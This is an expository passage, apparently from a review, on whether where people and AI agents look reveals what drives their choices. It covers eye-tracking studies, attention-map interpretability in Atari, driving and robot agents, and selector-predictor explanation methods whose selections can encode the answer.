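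Leaving out trials in which the prompt never triggers can distort such experiments. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* raises this concern about the moral-choice experiment, which left out the 16% of trials where people never looked at both answers for long enough. If someone stares at their favourite and gives the other option half a second, the prompt triggers when the favourite is the target but not when the other option is. Dropping the untriggered trials therefore leaves too many in which people already preferred the target. Le Pelley and Newell kept all their trials, so this bias cannot explain their result.

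They also changed when people chose, though, without changing where people looked. If a person's preference wavers and their eyes follow it, a prompt given while they look at the risky option would come when they already lean towards it. The look would then be a sign of that preference and need not have caused it. The flash in Pleskac and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because it came before people had seen the options, so it is better evidence for use, at least in close decisions.

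### Valuing an option before looking at it

None of these experiments explains what draws the eyes to an option. Cavanagh, Malalasekera and colleagues (2019), in *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes*, studied this in two macaques, which completed 11,649 and 9,518 choice trials. Each picture stood for a size or probability of reward. The monkeys had seen some pictures more than 100 times before testing and had learned others earlier the same day, in ten practice trials each. They could look wherever they liked and chose by moving a joystick.

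The monkeys' first look came about 150 milliseconds after the pair of pictures appeared, and it tended to land on the more valuable one. They must have judged the pictures in their peripheral vision, through covert attention. The first look came before the choice, as the order condition requires, but the monkeys had already begun to compare the options by then.

This result seems to conflict with the students' first looks, which were unrelated to how much they liked the snacks. Cavanagh and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the difference, because people in such experiments see each food picture only a few times. The monkeys' behaviour supports this. With newly learned pictures, their first looks were close to random at the start of a session and went increasingly to the better picture as they gained experience, even though their choices were close to their best from the start.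 A first look can therefore reflect preference in an expert but not in a beginner, even if both choose equally well.

When a new picture appeared beside a familiar one, both monkeys strongly tended to look at the new one first, but neither tended to choose it, and one monkey slightly favoured the familiar picture. An observer who inferred preference from the first look would have mistaken interest in something new for a wish to have it.

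Cavanagh and colleagues also examined trials in which a monkey looked at only one of the two pictures before choosing. The monkey was more likely to choose that picture, and its value influenced the choice more, but the value of the other picture still had an effect. The monkey had not looked at the other picture earlier in the trial, so memory of such a look cannot explain this effect. Exclusivity therefore fails over the whole of these trials, not only from moment to moment. A higher value for the picture not yet looked at also shortened the look at the first picture and made the monkey more likely to look at the other.

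These results come from only two animals, which had far more practice than most people get in an experiment and rarely looked more than twice before choosing. But people also have long experience with some of their options, such as the snacks they usually buy.

### Looking after deciding

Bhatnagar and Orquin (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, combined 18 articles on whether attention influences choice. According to Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, a later version of that analysis found that directing attention to one of two options typically raises the chance of choosing it from 50% to between 52 and 54%. By contrast, the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich had introduced, often discounts an option's value by 70% while the person looks away from it.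 The two figures measure different things, and a brief flash shifts attention less than a long look does. Still, Zylberberg and colleagues suspected that part of the link between gaze and choice arises after people have decided.

They derived two predictions from that model and checked them against data from six earlier food-choice studies. The first concerns snacks that people like a lot. Subtracting the drift while looking right from the drift while looking left gives the effect of gaze on each step:

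d(r_left − θ r_right) − d(θ r_left − r_right) = d(1 − θ)(r_left + r_right)

The effect grows with the sum of the ratings. It is 0.0014 per millisecond for snacks rated 4 and 6, and 0.00056 for snacks rated 1 and 3, although the ratings differ by 2 in both pairs. The last look should therefore predict the choice better when people like both snacks. In the four datasets that recorded the last look, it predicted the choice no better when people liked both, and in some it did worse.

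The second prediction concerns choices that go against a person's own ratings. Under the attentional model, looking at a snack makes a person more likely to choose it, so someone who picks the lower-rated snack has probably looked at it a lot. A person can choose the higher-rated snack without this extra attention. The extra time that people spend looking at the chosen snack should therefore be greater when they choose the lower-rated one. Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant difference in any dataset.

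The first failure might mean only that looking adds a fixed bonus to an option instead of multiplying its value. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (Hayes and Touchard, 2026) compared the two possibilities in 133 people who chose between symbols whose rewards they had learned by trial and error. A fixed bonus fitted better in one experiment and multiplication in the other. But a fixed bonus does not correct the second prediction, because the worse snack would still need more looking to be chosen. The ratings could also be inaccurate, since a choice that seems to contradict them may reflect what the person wanted at that moment. But the attentional model still made the wrong prediction when Zylberberg and colleagues allowed the snacks' values to vary randomly between trials.

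They then built a model in which gaze has no effect on the decision. The tally drifts towards the better snack at the same rate wherever the person looks. When it reaches a threshold, the person has committed to a choice, though an observer sees nothing happen. The hand starts to move towards the key and, after a delay averaging 0.35 seconds, the eyes go to the chosen snack and stay there. The eyes usually arrive before the finger presses the key, so the last look before the key press usually falls on the chosen snack. If this were the whole explanation, both use and order would be false, because the informative look would only reflect a decision the person had already made.

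This model explains why the last look predicts the choice, and why it does so equally well whether people like the snacks a little or a lot. It also explains why people spend the same extra time looking at the chosen snack whether or not the choice matches their ratings. Finally, it accounts for the *gaze cascade*, in which the chance that a person is looking at the item they will choose rises gradually before the key press. The eyes jump to the chosen snack at different times on different trials, so the average over many trials rises smoothly.

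If people sometimes press the key before their eyes reach the snack they have chosen, the share of time spent looking at that snack should keep rising after the key press, and it does. Most people looked at the chosen snack for a larger share of the 200 milliseconds after the key press than of the 200 before it. They could hardly have been gathering evidence for a choice they had already reported, although they might have kept thinking about it. In many versions of the task, the rejected snack also disappears at the key press, so people may have learned to look at the one that stays.

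Some of this success depends on added assumptions. People choose faster when they like both snacks, and the attentional model explains this without further assumptions. Zylberberg and colleagues had to assume that evidence about well-liked snacks is noisier, so that the tally reaches a threshold sooner. They also chose the length of the eye delay to match the size of the effects they wanted to explain. Other delays gave the same pattern of results, but with effects of a different size. In monkeys that report simple decisions with their eyes, the delay from commitment to eye movement is only about 0.1 seconds.

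A more serious problem is that total looking time predicts choice more strongly in people than in the model. The first look is especially informative because it often ends well before the decision. On trials with two or three looks in all, people were more likely to choose the snack they looked at first if that look was longer, so gaze is connected with the choice before the decision is made. The model predicts no link between the length of the first look and the choice on trials with more than one look.

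Brain studies also suggest that looking matters during the decision. In *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison*, magnetic pulses to a brain area involved in eye movements weakened the effect of gaze on choices between high-value options. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that looking at an option strengthened signals of its accumulated value in the frontal part of the brain.

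Zylberberg and colleagues therefore tried a combined model, in which looking influences the tally until the person commits, and the eyes then move to the chosen snack. It accounted for the last look better than the attentional model alone, but it still predicted too much extra looking when people chose the worse snack, and too weak a link between the first look and the choice. They concluded that gaze before the key press probably reflects both the decision process and its aftermath, though none of their models describes the mixture correctly.

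*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* describes an experiment in which people sometimes chose the item they liked and sometimes the one they disliked. They looked more at the better item in the first case and at the worse item in the second. One explanation is that people attend to whatever suits their current goal. Zylberberg and colleagues offer a simpler one, that people look at the item they have already chosen at the end of the trial, whatever their reason for choosing it. Under either explanation, a long look at an item does not show that the person likes it.

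Early looks are therefore better evidence of what shaped a choice than the last look is. Zylberberg and colleagues removed the final 500 milliseconds before the key press from some of their plots to exclude eye movements related to the response. An observer could do the same with any gaze record, but people commit at a different point on every trial, so a fixed cut will remove some looks that helped form the decision and keep others that came after it.

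## Agents built to see only through an attention map

Researchers cannot trace how the sight of a snack leads to a choice in a person's brain, so they infer it from where the person looks, what they choose and the timing of both. An artificial agent is easier to study because researchers can list every connection between the screen and the decision. Mott and colleagues' Atari agent is well suited to this, because they designed it so that everything it takes from the picture has to pass through its attention maps.

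At each step, the agent works as follows:

1. It receives one colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. Two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, reduce the frame to a grid of 27 rows and 20 columns.
2. A recurrent layer combines each cell of the grid with its neighbours and with what the layer kept from earlier steps. It gives each cell 128 numbers, of which 8 form the key and 120 the value.
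3. The network adds 64 numbers that encode the cell's position to both the key and the value. Without them, the averaging in step 5 would erase where things were.
4. A separate memory, which also chooses the moves, produces four queries from its state at the end of the previous step.
5. The network compares each query with all 540 keys and turns the scores into attention weights. This gives four maps, and each map produces its own weighted average of the values.
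6. The four averages go to the memory, together with the four queries, the previous action and the previous reward. The memory then gives a probability for each move (the *policy*) and an estimate of the points still to come.

The values on the grid contain 64,800 numbers before the position codes are added, and the four averages contain 736, so the averages cannot preserve most of the picture. The agent still plays well. On a scale where a human player scores 100%, its median score over 57 games was 407%, compared with 285% for a similar agent without attention or memory.

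### The evidence for the maps

Mott and colleagues claim that the attention stage "allows direct observation of the information used by the agent" to choose its actions, though they later add that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story". They support the claim with three tests.

The most vivid example comes from Seaquest, a submarine game. At the start of an episode, researchers pasted in a fish coming from the left, which never happens in training. The attention map highlighted the fish, and the agent moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the pixels, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent used what the map highlighted, because only the fish had changed. However, it is a single illustrated sequence, and it doesn't show what else the agent relied on.

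Seaquest is also an odd choice for this. In a separate comparison of seven games, an agent with fixed queries, which could not use memory to redirect its attention, scored 1,436% in Seaquest, while the normal agent scored 28%. Mott and colleagues attribute this to the very specific pattern that enemies follow in the game. The normal agent did much better in five of the other games, so redirecting its attention usually helps it play.

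The second test used a method that Sam Greydanus and colleagues had introduced. A trained agent played for more than 200 frames and then received the last frame again and again, each time with a small blur at a different point. The sensitivity at a point is

S = ½ ‖π(blurred frame) − π(original frame)‖²

where π is the list of move probabilities. The same formula with the points estimate in place of π shows what that estimate depends on. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the sensitive points matched the agent's attention maps well.

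The agent's moves and its points estimate matched different attention maps, however. Blurring changed the moves mostly around the player and along its immediate path. The map that scans corridors further ahead matched the points estimate, which helps train the agent but does not choose its moves during play. A viewer who sees that map highlight a distant corridor may therefore be wrong to conclude that the agent turned because of it.

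The blur test is also limited because it blurred only the last frame, so anything the agent remembered from the previous 200 frames stayed intact. If the agent was relying on its memory of a ghost it had passed, blurring the ghost's current position might have had little effect.

In the third test, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the map's highest weight to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. This removes weights that are too small to see on the map but can add up to most of the average. For example, if one cell has a weight of 0.2 and the other 539 share the remaining 0.8 equally, each of those has a weight of about 0.0015 and looks black. The map then shows a single bright dot, although four-fifths of the average comes from the other cells.

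They ran the test on four games, with 15 runs for each version. The agent kept 88% of its normal score in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of between 11 and 29 percentage points. They concluded that performance does not degrade. The average weighted by precision is about 93%, give or take 7 points, which is consistent with no loss but also with a loss of 10 or 15%. The agent clearly gets most of what it needs from the bright cells, though these scores don't show what those cells contain.

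### How much of the screen one cell covers

A bright cell draws on more of the screen than the 8-by-8 square of pixels under it, and the layer sizes in the paper's appendix show how much more. Each layer widens the area by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the distance in pixels between its inputs:

| Stage | Filter width | Distance between inputs | Width covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8 | 1 | 8 |
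| Second convolution | 4 | 4 | 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 |
| Recurrent layer, current frame | 3 | 8 | 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 |
| Recurrent layer, each earlier step | 3 | 8 | 16 more |

One cell therefore summarises about 36 by 36 pixels of the current frame, an area 20 times larger than its own square. (The main text of the paper mentions three convolutional layers and the appendix two. The two in the appendix give exactly the 27-by-20 grid, and a third could not make the area smaller.)

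The last row matters most. At every step, the recurrent layer mixes each cell's stored state with those of its immediate neighbours, so information can move one cell per step. The longest side of the grid has 27 cells, so information from the top edge could reach the bottom edge in about 26 steps. The agent repeats each action for four frames, so 26 steps take 104 frames, or less than two seconds of play. A cell in the middle could receive information from the whole screen in half that time.

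Training could also reward the agent for using this route. The network learns from stretches of 50 steps, so if a relayed detail improved a move 26 steps later, the learning signal could travel back that far. But the detail would have to survive being mixed with other content at every step, and the pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have the most influence. A relay across the whole screen therefore seems much less likely than one across a few cells.

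Some blending over time is probably necessary because the agent receives only one frame at each step, and one frame cannot show which way a ball is moving. Either the recurrent layer or the memory used to choose moves has to supply the direction.

### Inputs that no map displays

The agent also receives its previous action and reward, which do not pass through the attention maps. These inputs make it easier for the agent to follow a fixed routine, because a move to the left, for example, can be enough to trigger the next move.

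The agent's memory is a less obvious input. An observer can at least partly inspect what it retains from earlier attention by replaying the earlier maps. But the memory can also track elapsed time, which no map shows, and many Atari games are so predictable that knowing the time may be almost as useful as seeing the screen.

The memory in the recurrent vision layer is harder to check. It stores details before the attention stage selects anything, so a bright cell can carry information about a place that has been dark on every map since the game began, and replaying the maps would not reveal this.

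An observer can account for non-image inputs by measuring the influence of each input channel. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025) did this for a simulated human arm that learned to press buttons and steer a toy car. They compared how much the agent relied on vision and on its sense of the arm's position, and found agents that depended too heavily on redundant senses. They computed these measures after the fact, so their method doesn't need a built-in attention map.

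### Why removing weak weights misses blended content

The weight-removal test changes how much each cell contributes to the average. It leaves the contents of the cells alone. As a simplification, suppose the value at cell i is a mixture in which location j has the share wᵢⱼ. The real influence of location j on the average is then

βⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢ wᵢⱼ

The map displays α, but the agent's decision depends on β. Suppose a bright cell has a weight of 0.95, its dark neighbour has a weight of 0.05, and each cell's value is 70% its own content and 30% its neighbour's. The dark cell's content then makes up 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.32 of the weighted average. After the test removes the dark cell's weight, the bright cell has a weight of 1, and the dark cell's content still makes up 0.30. The agent would therefore play almost as well after the removal, whether or not it depended on the dark location.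 Real networks mix their inputs in more complicated ways, but the test misses blended content in them for the same reason.

Information from dark parts of the map could leak into bright ones, but nobody has shown that this agent's moves depend on it. The closest evidence comes from *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025), which compares this agent's maps with those of the paper's own Atari agent. In Space Invaders, one of this agent's maps was bright to the upper left of the enemies and another to the lower left. In Riverraid, a map was bright beside a fuel tank. These offsets would be consistent with blending if the bright cells contained information about the enemies and the tank. They could also come from stretching a coarse grid over the screen, which is part of the paper's explanation.

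Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured leakage directly in image classifiers in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. They took features from one part of a bird, such as the wing, and trained a simple classifier to predict attributes of every part from them. If features were local, a part's own features should predict its attributes much more accurately than other parts' features do. With DINOv3, a widely used vision model, the advantage was only 0.019 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.070 when the researchers stopped the parts from exchanging information inside the network. In photographs of faces, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. Real correlations, such as a bird's head and wings having the same colour, remain when the exchange is blocked, so the increase is a measure of the leakage.

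*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) showed that decisions can depend on such leaks. The study tested bird classifiers that justify each answer by crediting evidence to parts of the image. When the researchers painted over a part with the average colour, existing models still credited it with 75 to 95% of its original evidence. When they made the models process each part alone, accuracy fell by between 33 and 82 percentage points. Some of that loss arose because the models had never worked with isolated parts, but retraining recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

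These models are transformers, in which every patch can exchange information with every other patch in each layer, whereas the Atari agent's filters reach only a few cells at a time. The results make it more plausible that a trained model will use a leak where its design allows one, but they can't be used to estimate how much information leaks in the Atari agent.

### Watching an empty spot

In games with balls or bullets, Mott and colleagues saw their agent keep its attention on empty places, which they called *trip wires*. In Space Invaders, two bright spots on the attention map followed the player's ship, one on each side. When a bullet crossed one of them, the ship moved the other way. In Breakout, attention was spread out around the ball at first, then narrowed to a line in its path, and the agent moved its paddle once the ball crossed that line.

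The agent can monitor a fixed spot, like a trip wire, because its queries have two parts. One part is compared with a cell's content, and the other with the numbers that encode the cell's position. A query that relies on position can stay on the same spot whatever is there. In the driving game Enduro, one of the four attention maps worked mostly this way and focused on the road just ahead of the car.

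An agent that checks a spot for bullets gets information even when the spot is empty. Suppose a bullet is there on one step in 16. Finding the bullet gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and finding nothing gives log₂ (16/15), or about 0.09 bits. That is very little information, but the agent learns from it that it can stay where it is.

Tests that remove things can miss trip wires. Blurring a patch of black background leaves it black, so the blur test would find that the spot has no influence on the moves. Built-in attention does display the spot, which Mott and colleagues mention as an advantage over the blur test. To confirm that a spot is a trip wire, an experimenter would have to add something to it, as Mott and colleagues did with the fish. They based their account of trip wires on watching the agent play.

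A cell's receptive field is larger than the small square that a viewer sees lit up. A cell centred on the trip wire begins to include a bullet when the bullet is still about 18 pixels away and the square is empty. The agent may therefore be tracking an approaching bullet when it appears to be guarding an empty spot. The two explanations predict different reaction times, so pasting in bullets at various distances could distinguish between them.

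An agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attends to squares where it can see nothing. In Generals.io, players look for an opponent's hidden general. The agent has 56 attention heads, each with its own attention map, and one head seemed to track where the general might be. At the start, this head's attention covered squares far enough from the agent's own base to be legal starting positions. After the first contact with the enemy, it shrank to about a third of the game map. Eleven turns later, with no new sighting, it had narrowed further, mostly to a single area, possibly because an opponent starting closer would have attacked by then.

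If that reading is correct, the agent's evidence was the absence of an attack near its own territory, but the map was bright over a distant area. The map would then show the agent's conclusion but not the evidence for it. This reading is tentative because, of the 56 heads, this one attended most to the general's location, and most of the others had no clear interpretation.

### A driving model with a separate route for the road

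Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, applied a similar design to self-driving cars. Their model predicts a car's path from a computer-drawn overhead view, 80 metres on each side, which shows lanes, traffic lights, other vehicles and the planned route. Adding attention alone to an existing driving model made its predictions less accurate and produced maps that highlighted almost anything that might matter. They therefore compressed the attended features into a single list of numbers to make the model more selective.

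The road layout did not fit through this bottleneck. Compressing it either crowded the maps or made the driving worse. The model therefore has a second branch, openly declared, that bypasses the bottleneck and delivers the road layout and similar background in full. As a result, a stretch of road that is dark on the map may still have shaped the car's path.

Information also takes a less visible route through the main branch. Its encoder has a large receptive field, so each cell of the 50-by-50 grid already describes a wide area before the model assigns any weights. Kim and Bansal then compute the weights with *dilated* convolutions, whose filters skip cells to reach further. Each cell covers 1.6 metres, so the widest filter, which reaches four cells in every direction, adds 6.4 metres on each side. They chose this wider reach because a pedestrian running towards a crossing means something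 different from one running elsewhere.

With the dilated filters, the model predicted paths more accurately and its maps became sparser, but it tended to attend to areas between objects. It may attend to the gap between two parked cars because the vehicle might have to fit through it, or because a cell there is a convenient source of information about both cars, and the map would look the same in either case.

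Kim and Bansal measured sparseness by entropy, −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ, which is about 7.8 when all 2,500 cells have equal weight and 2.3 when ten cells share the weight equally. Adding position codes made the maps even sparser and aligned them better with objects. Path predictions became slightly less accurate but were still better than the original model's. Kim and Bansal describe this as "some tension" between sparse maps and performance. Low entropy only means that the weight is concentrated in a few cells. If a network blends more information across cells before the attention stage, its map can be sparser but leave out more of what influenced the decision.

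Kim and Bansal also deleted vehicles or switched traffic lights in the input, and the maps changed sensibly. In one case, attention moved from a vehicle to a stop sign. These examples test what the map responds to, but testing whether it explains the car's driving would also require checking how the car's path changed. In other examples, the map did not highlight oncoming lanes at a junction, and Kim and Bansal could not say whether the model had failed to consider those lanes or the map had failed to show that it did. The map alone cannot settle this, because a second branch also gives the model the road layout.

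### The same audit on newer agents

Pham and Cangelosi tried to remove the blending by using filters that do not overlap, so each cell of the map depends only on its own square of the screen. The agent receives four frames at once, so a cell can also include that square's recent past.

This closes the path through the receptive field, but the design does not condense the grid after weighting it. Mott and colleagues' Atari agent adds the weighted cells together, which makes a cell with a low weight hard to recover. Pham and Cangelosi's agent multiplies each cell by its weight and passes on the whole grid. A cell with a weight of 0.001 keeps all its content at a thousandth of the size, and a later layer could scale it back up. Pham and Cangelosi judged the maps by eye in 57 games, which cannot establish that the agent ignores the cells that look dark.

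Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *GuidedAttention*, which presents the points a robot arm marks on its camera image as an interpretable stage between perception and action. The arm learns from human demonstrations and marks a few points, such as the bottom of a ring and the base of the pole the ring should go over. A user can inspect the points and correct any wrong ones by clicking on the first frame.

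In the standard version, the robot does not act on the points themselves. A transformer processes the whole image and produces a list of numbers f for each point, and the robot's policy receives f. The displayed position p is only a summary of it:

p = Af + b

Here p has two numbers, f has many more, and A and b are learned. Any f can be split into two parts,

f = A⁺(p − b) + n, with An = 0

where A⁺ converts a position back into the shortest list that would produce it. The remainder n has no effect on the displayed point, but the policy receives it. If f had three numbers and the display showed the first two, the third would be n. It could describe the tabletop, the lighting or anything else in the image.

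Murooka and colleagues recognised that many lists match the same point. They trained the network to keep f close to A⁺(p − b), which makes the remainder n small. During training, they also randomly switched the policy's input between f and a list rebuilt from the correct position, which has no remainder.

One of their experiments shows why the switching was needed. They trained a version without it, and the robot succeeded in 81% of familiar trials using its own points. When they supplied the correct points, which removed the remainder, success fell to 26%, so the policy must have depended on the remainder in some way. It may have used useful information in the remainder, or it may have failed only because it had never received a list without one.

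With the switching, the robot succeeds in 84% of familiar trials when it receives the correct points, so it can manage without the remainder. Whether it ignores the remainder when there is one is a different matter. Murooka and colleagues also built a version whose policy receives only the coordinates. These are the success rates in simulation, each based on 90 trials:

| Condition | Full list, own points | Full list, corrected points | Coordinates only, own points | Coordinates only, corrected points |
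|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | 83% | 84% | 84% | 88% |
| Objects in new positions | 56% | 70% | 56% | 69% |
| Cluttered tabletop pattern | 46% | 77% | 70% | 81% |
| New positions and clutter | 34% | 68% | 39% | 63% |

In familiar scenes, the coordinates alone are enough. On a cluttered tabletop, the version with the full list does much worse, which suggests that the clutter disturbs the policy through the remainder. The effects of corrections also suggest this. Correcting the coordinates-only version just moves the points and raises success by 11 percentage points, while correcting the full-list version also removes the remainder and raises success by 31.

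The two versions were trained separately, so the difference could also arise because one places its points less accurately on a cluttered table. The gap nearly disappears when the objects have also moved. Feeding the standard policy A⁺(p − b), computed from its own predicted points, would distinguish these explanations, because it would remove the remainder but keep any errors in the points. For now, the points are a good record of what the robot needs in familiar scenes, but they leave out some of what affects it in unfamiliar ones.

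The coordinates-only version blocks this path but not the others. Its policy also receives the robot's joint angles, and the transformer processes the whole image before choosing each point.

### Selecting pixels before extracting features

All the agents described so far extract features and then select among them. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) calls this *late masking*. In *early masking*, one network selects part of the image and a second network receives only the pixels in that part, so no earlier layer can have mixed in information from the rest of the image.

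*Attention from Action, for Action* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot system called Seeker. Seeker ranks the patches of a camera image by attention weight, keeps the fewest that together hold 80% of the weight, and crops the image to a box around them. A separate policy network then receives the cropped pixels. On six simulated tasks, robots using Seeker succeeded in 63% of trials, compared with 42% for a policy that used Seeker's attention-weighted features without cropping, though that policy also used a different image encoder. Giving a policy cropped pixels instead of attention-weighted features therefore need not make it perform worse.

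The crop still does not show everything the robot uses. The policy also receives the robot's position, an uncropped view from a camera on its wrist, and the position and size of the crop, which Seeker chooses after processing the whole image. Zhuang and colleagues note that in some phases of a task the robot's position and habitual movements may be enough to predict the next action, in which case training does little to teach Seeker where to look. When they trained it on both cameras at once, the crop sometimes drifted to the next target at a stage when the wrist camera was often the more informative view. An observer watching the crop would have seen the robot's next target but not what was guiding its hand.

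## How the choice of where to look carries information

Seeker's policy network receives the position of the crop as well as the pixels inside it. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an agent whose controller receives positions and no pixels at all. This agent, AttentionAgent, plays two video games. In CarRacing it drives a car, seen from above, around a random track. In DoomTakeCover it dodges fireballs by moving left, moving right or standing still. At each step, the agent works as follows:

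1. It shrinks the frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into overlapping patches, each 7 pixels wide and 4 pixels from the next. This gives 23 rows of 23, or 529 patches.
2. It turns the 147 colour values in each patch into a key and a query of four numbers each.
3. Each patch has one vote, which it divides among all 529 patches, including itself. A softmax over the matches between keys and queries sets the shares.
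4. The agent adds up the votes for each patch and ranks the patches.
5. It passes the row and column of the top ten, in order of rank, to the controller, a recurrent network with 16 units. The controller chooses the move.

The controller therefore receives 20 numbers. AttentionAgent has no values to average, so a patch's contents can affect the move only by changing which patches reach the top ten and in what order.

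Picking a top ten is not a smooth operation, so the agent can't be trained in the way networks usually are. Tang and colleagues instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many settings of the agent's 3,667 parameters and moves towards the ones that score best.

### Playing from coordinates alone

Over 100 test episodes, AttentionAgent averaged 914 points in CarRacing, where 900 counts as solving the task. In DoomTakeCover it averaged 1,125 against a threshold of 750, although its scores varied widely between episodes.

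The agent also performed well in scenery it had not seen in training. In CarRacing, Tang and colleagues changed the colours of the road and grass, put black bars down the sides of the screen or added a red blob, and the agent still averaged between 866 and 900. In DoomTakeCover, it averaged between 934 and 1,120 with higher walls, a new floor texture or a floating sign. They compared it with an agent that compresses the whole frame into a summary. The black bars cut that second agent's CarRacing score from 901 to 166, and each of the three Doom changes cut its DoomTakeCover score from 959 to below 250.

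Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain this robustness by saying that the agent decides "solely on these patches" and ignores the rest. That is true of the controller in one respect, because the picture affects it only through the selected coordinates. Its memory holds only earlier coordinates, so an observer with the full list of past and present selections would learn nothing more about its decisions from the rest of the picture.

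All 529 patches vote on which ten are selected, and any of them can be chosen. Two frames can match at the ten locations selected in one of them and still lead to different moves, because in the other frame a fireball elsewhere takes one of the ten places. The agent's decisions therefore depend on information encoded in which patches are selected. Repainting the ten selected patches would not change the move if the same patches were still selected in the same order.

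### What a coordinate stands for

According to Tang and colleagues, the controller can dodge a fireball whose image it never receives because the selector has learned what to look for as well as where it is. They collected vote totals from 20 test episodes and examined patches with high, borderline and low totals. The patches with the most votes contained fire in DoomTakeCover and the red and white markers at bends in CarRacing. Patches near the top 5% threshold showed wall textures and road edges, and those with almost no votes were mostly blank. A controller that evolved alongside this selector can treat a high-ranking coordinate as the position of a fireball.

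Transformers normally add position codes to their inputs, but AttentionAgent leaves them out, so moving a patch to another part of the screen does not change its votes. The selector therefore cannot choose the top left corner as an arbitrary signal for "move left" unless something in that corner attracts votes.

However, the agent has to select ten patches even when fewer than ten contain anything useful. In DoomTakeCover, it placed some on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses these patches as anchors for estimating its distance from the fireballs. They did not test this, and the panel never moves, so the controller could have learned its position without receiving it as input. The panel patches may only fill slots that fireballs leave empty. In that case, the controller could still infer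 from six panel patches that at most four patches contain fire. Shifting the panel coordinates slightly before they reach the controller would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that relies on anchors should then misjudge its distances.

A clearer example comes from a version of CarRacing in which random noise replaces the grass. The agent trained on grass failed there, averaging −58 points. Tang and colleagues then trained a new agent in the noisy version, and it averaged 577 points even though all its selected patches fell on the noise. According to Tang and Ha, it appears to estimate where the lane is from the number of selected patches on the left and right. The agent therefore seems to use the gaps between the selected patches to locate the road, but someone watching the map would conclude that it pays no attention to the road.

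The scores rose from 452 with five patches to 577 with ten and 660 with twenty, which fits the explanation that the agent is counting. If patches land at random on the noise and half of the noise is on the left, the share of K patches that lands there has a typical error of √(0.25/K), or 22 percentage points with five patches, 16 with ten and 11 with twenty.

### How much a selection can carry

The number of ways to choose 10 patches from 529 sets a limit on what the selection can convey:

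log₂ C(529, 10) ≈ 68.6 bits

The controller also receives the patches in order of rank, and ten patches have 10! possible orders, which adds 21.8 bits:

log₂ (529 × 528 × … × 520) ≈ 90.3 bits

A choice among three moves needs only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so the coordinates could hold a complete decision more than fifty times over.

These figures are upper bounds, which the agent could reach only if every possible selection were equally likely. Real selections are far more limited because neighbouring patches overlap and look alike, so they tend to be selected together. If a single fireball determined all ten patches, and they always formed the same clump in the same order, the clump would have at most 529 positions and the selection would carry at most about 9 bits. That is still more than five times the information needed to specify the move.

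The calculation shows that a short list of locations can contain a decision. It cannot show that a selector has made the decision and is passing it on, because an honest report of where the fireballs are would also fit the calculation.

### When a selector and a predictor learn together

AttentionAgent's selector and controller evolved together, so the controller could adapt to whatever the selector's choices happened to mean. Jethani and colleagues analysed this situation for methods that explain classifications. In these methods, a *selector* sees the whole input and reveals a few of its features (pixels, words or measurements). A *predictor* then has to name the class from what the selector reveals. In L2X, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, the number of revealed features is fixed in advance. INVASE, a method by Yoon and colleagues, lets the number vary between inputs but charges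 a penalty for every feature. Training looks for the selector and predictor that together maximise the average of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)

Here x is the input, y is the correct class and s is the selection. The masked input m(x, s) keeps the selected features and blanks out the others, and q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class. The penalty R(s) grows with the number of selected features, and λ sets its weight. L2X has no penalty because it fixes the number of selected features in advance.

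This formula doesn't require the predictor to use the values of the revealed features. The pattern of blanks shows which features the selector chose, and a predictor trained alongside the selector can learn what each choice means. L2X produced the single-pixel result on handwritten digits in this way, with 96.0% accuracy, close to the 97.8% of a network given the whole image. Almost none of that accuracy came from the pixel's brightness. EVAL-X, a predictor trained on randomly chosen pixels, had not learned what the selector's choices meant, and it scored 11.4% on the same selections, where guessing gives about 10%.

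Jethani and colleagues proved that such codes are the best solution to the training problem. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the input fully determines the class, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the training objective penalizes each extra feature revealed. Under these assumptions, the selector in the best selector-predictor pair reveals at most one feature of any input.

The proof counts selections. A selector that may reveal up to n of D features has

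N(n) = C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n)

selections available. With n = 1 this comes to D + 1, which is more than the number of classes. The selector can therefore classify the input itself and use a different selection for each class, and the predictor only has to look up the answer. The predictions are perfect, so no other pair can do better, and any pair that reveals more features pays a higher penalty.

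For the digits, the selector can use 785 possible selections to distinguish the ten classes, including revealing nothing, which carries no penalty. Jethani and colleagues saw signs of this in a method they built for comparison, which identified some 1s and 7s by revealing few pixels or none.

The argument also extends to cases where the input leaves the class uncertain. Each selection then stands for a set of class probabilities. With two classes, 785 selections can transmit the probability of one class in steps of about 0.13 percentage points. Allowing a second pixel raises the number of selections to 307,721.

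In all these codes, the selector computes the answer before it reveals anything, much as people's eyes move to a snack they have already chosen. The codes therefore violate the order condition as well as exclusivity.

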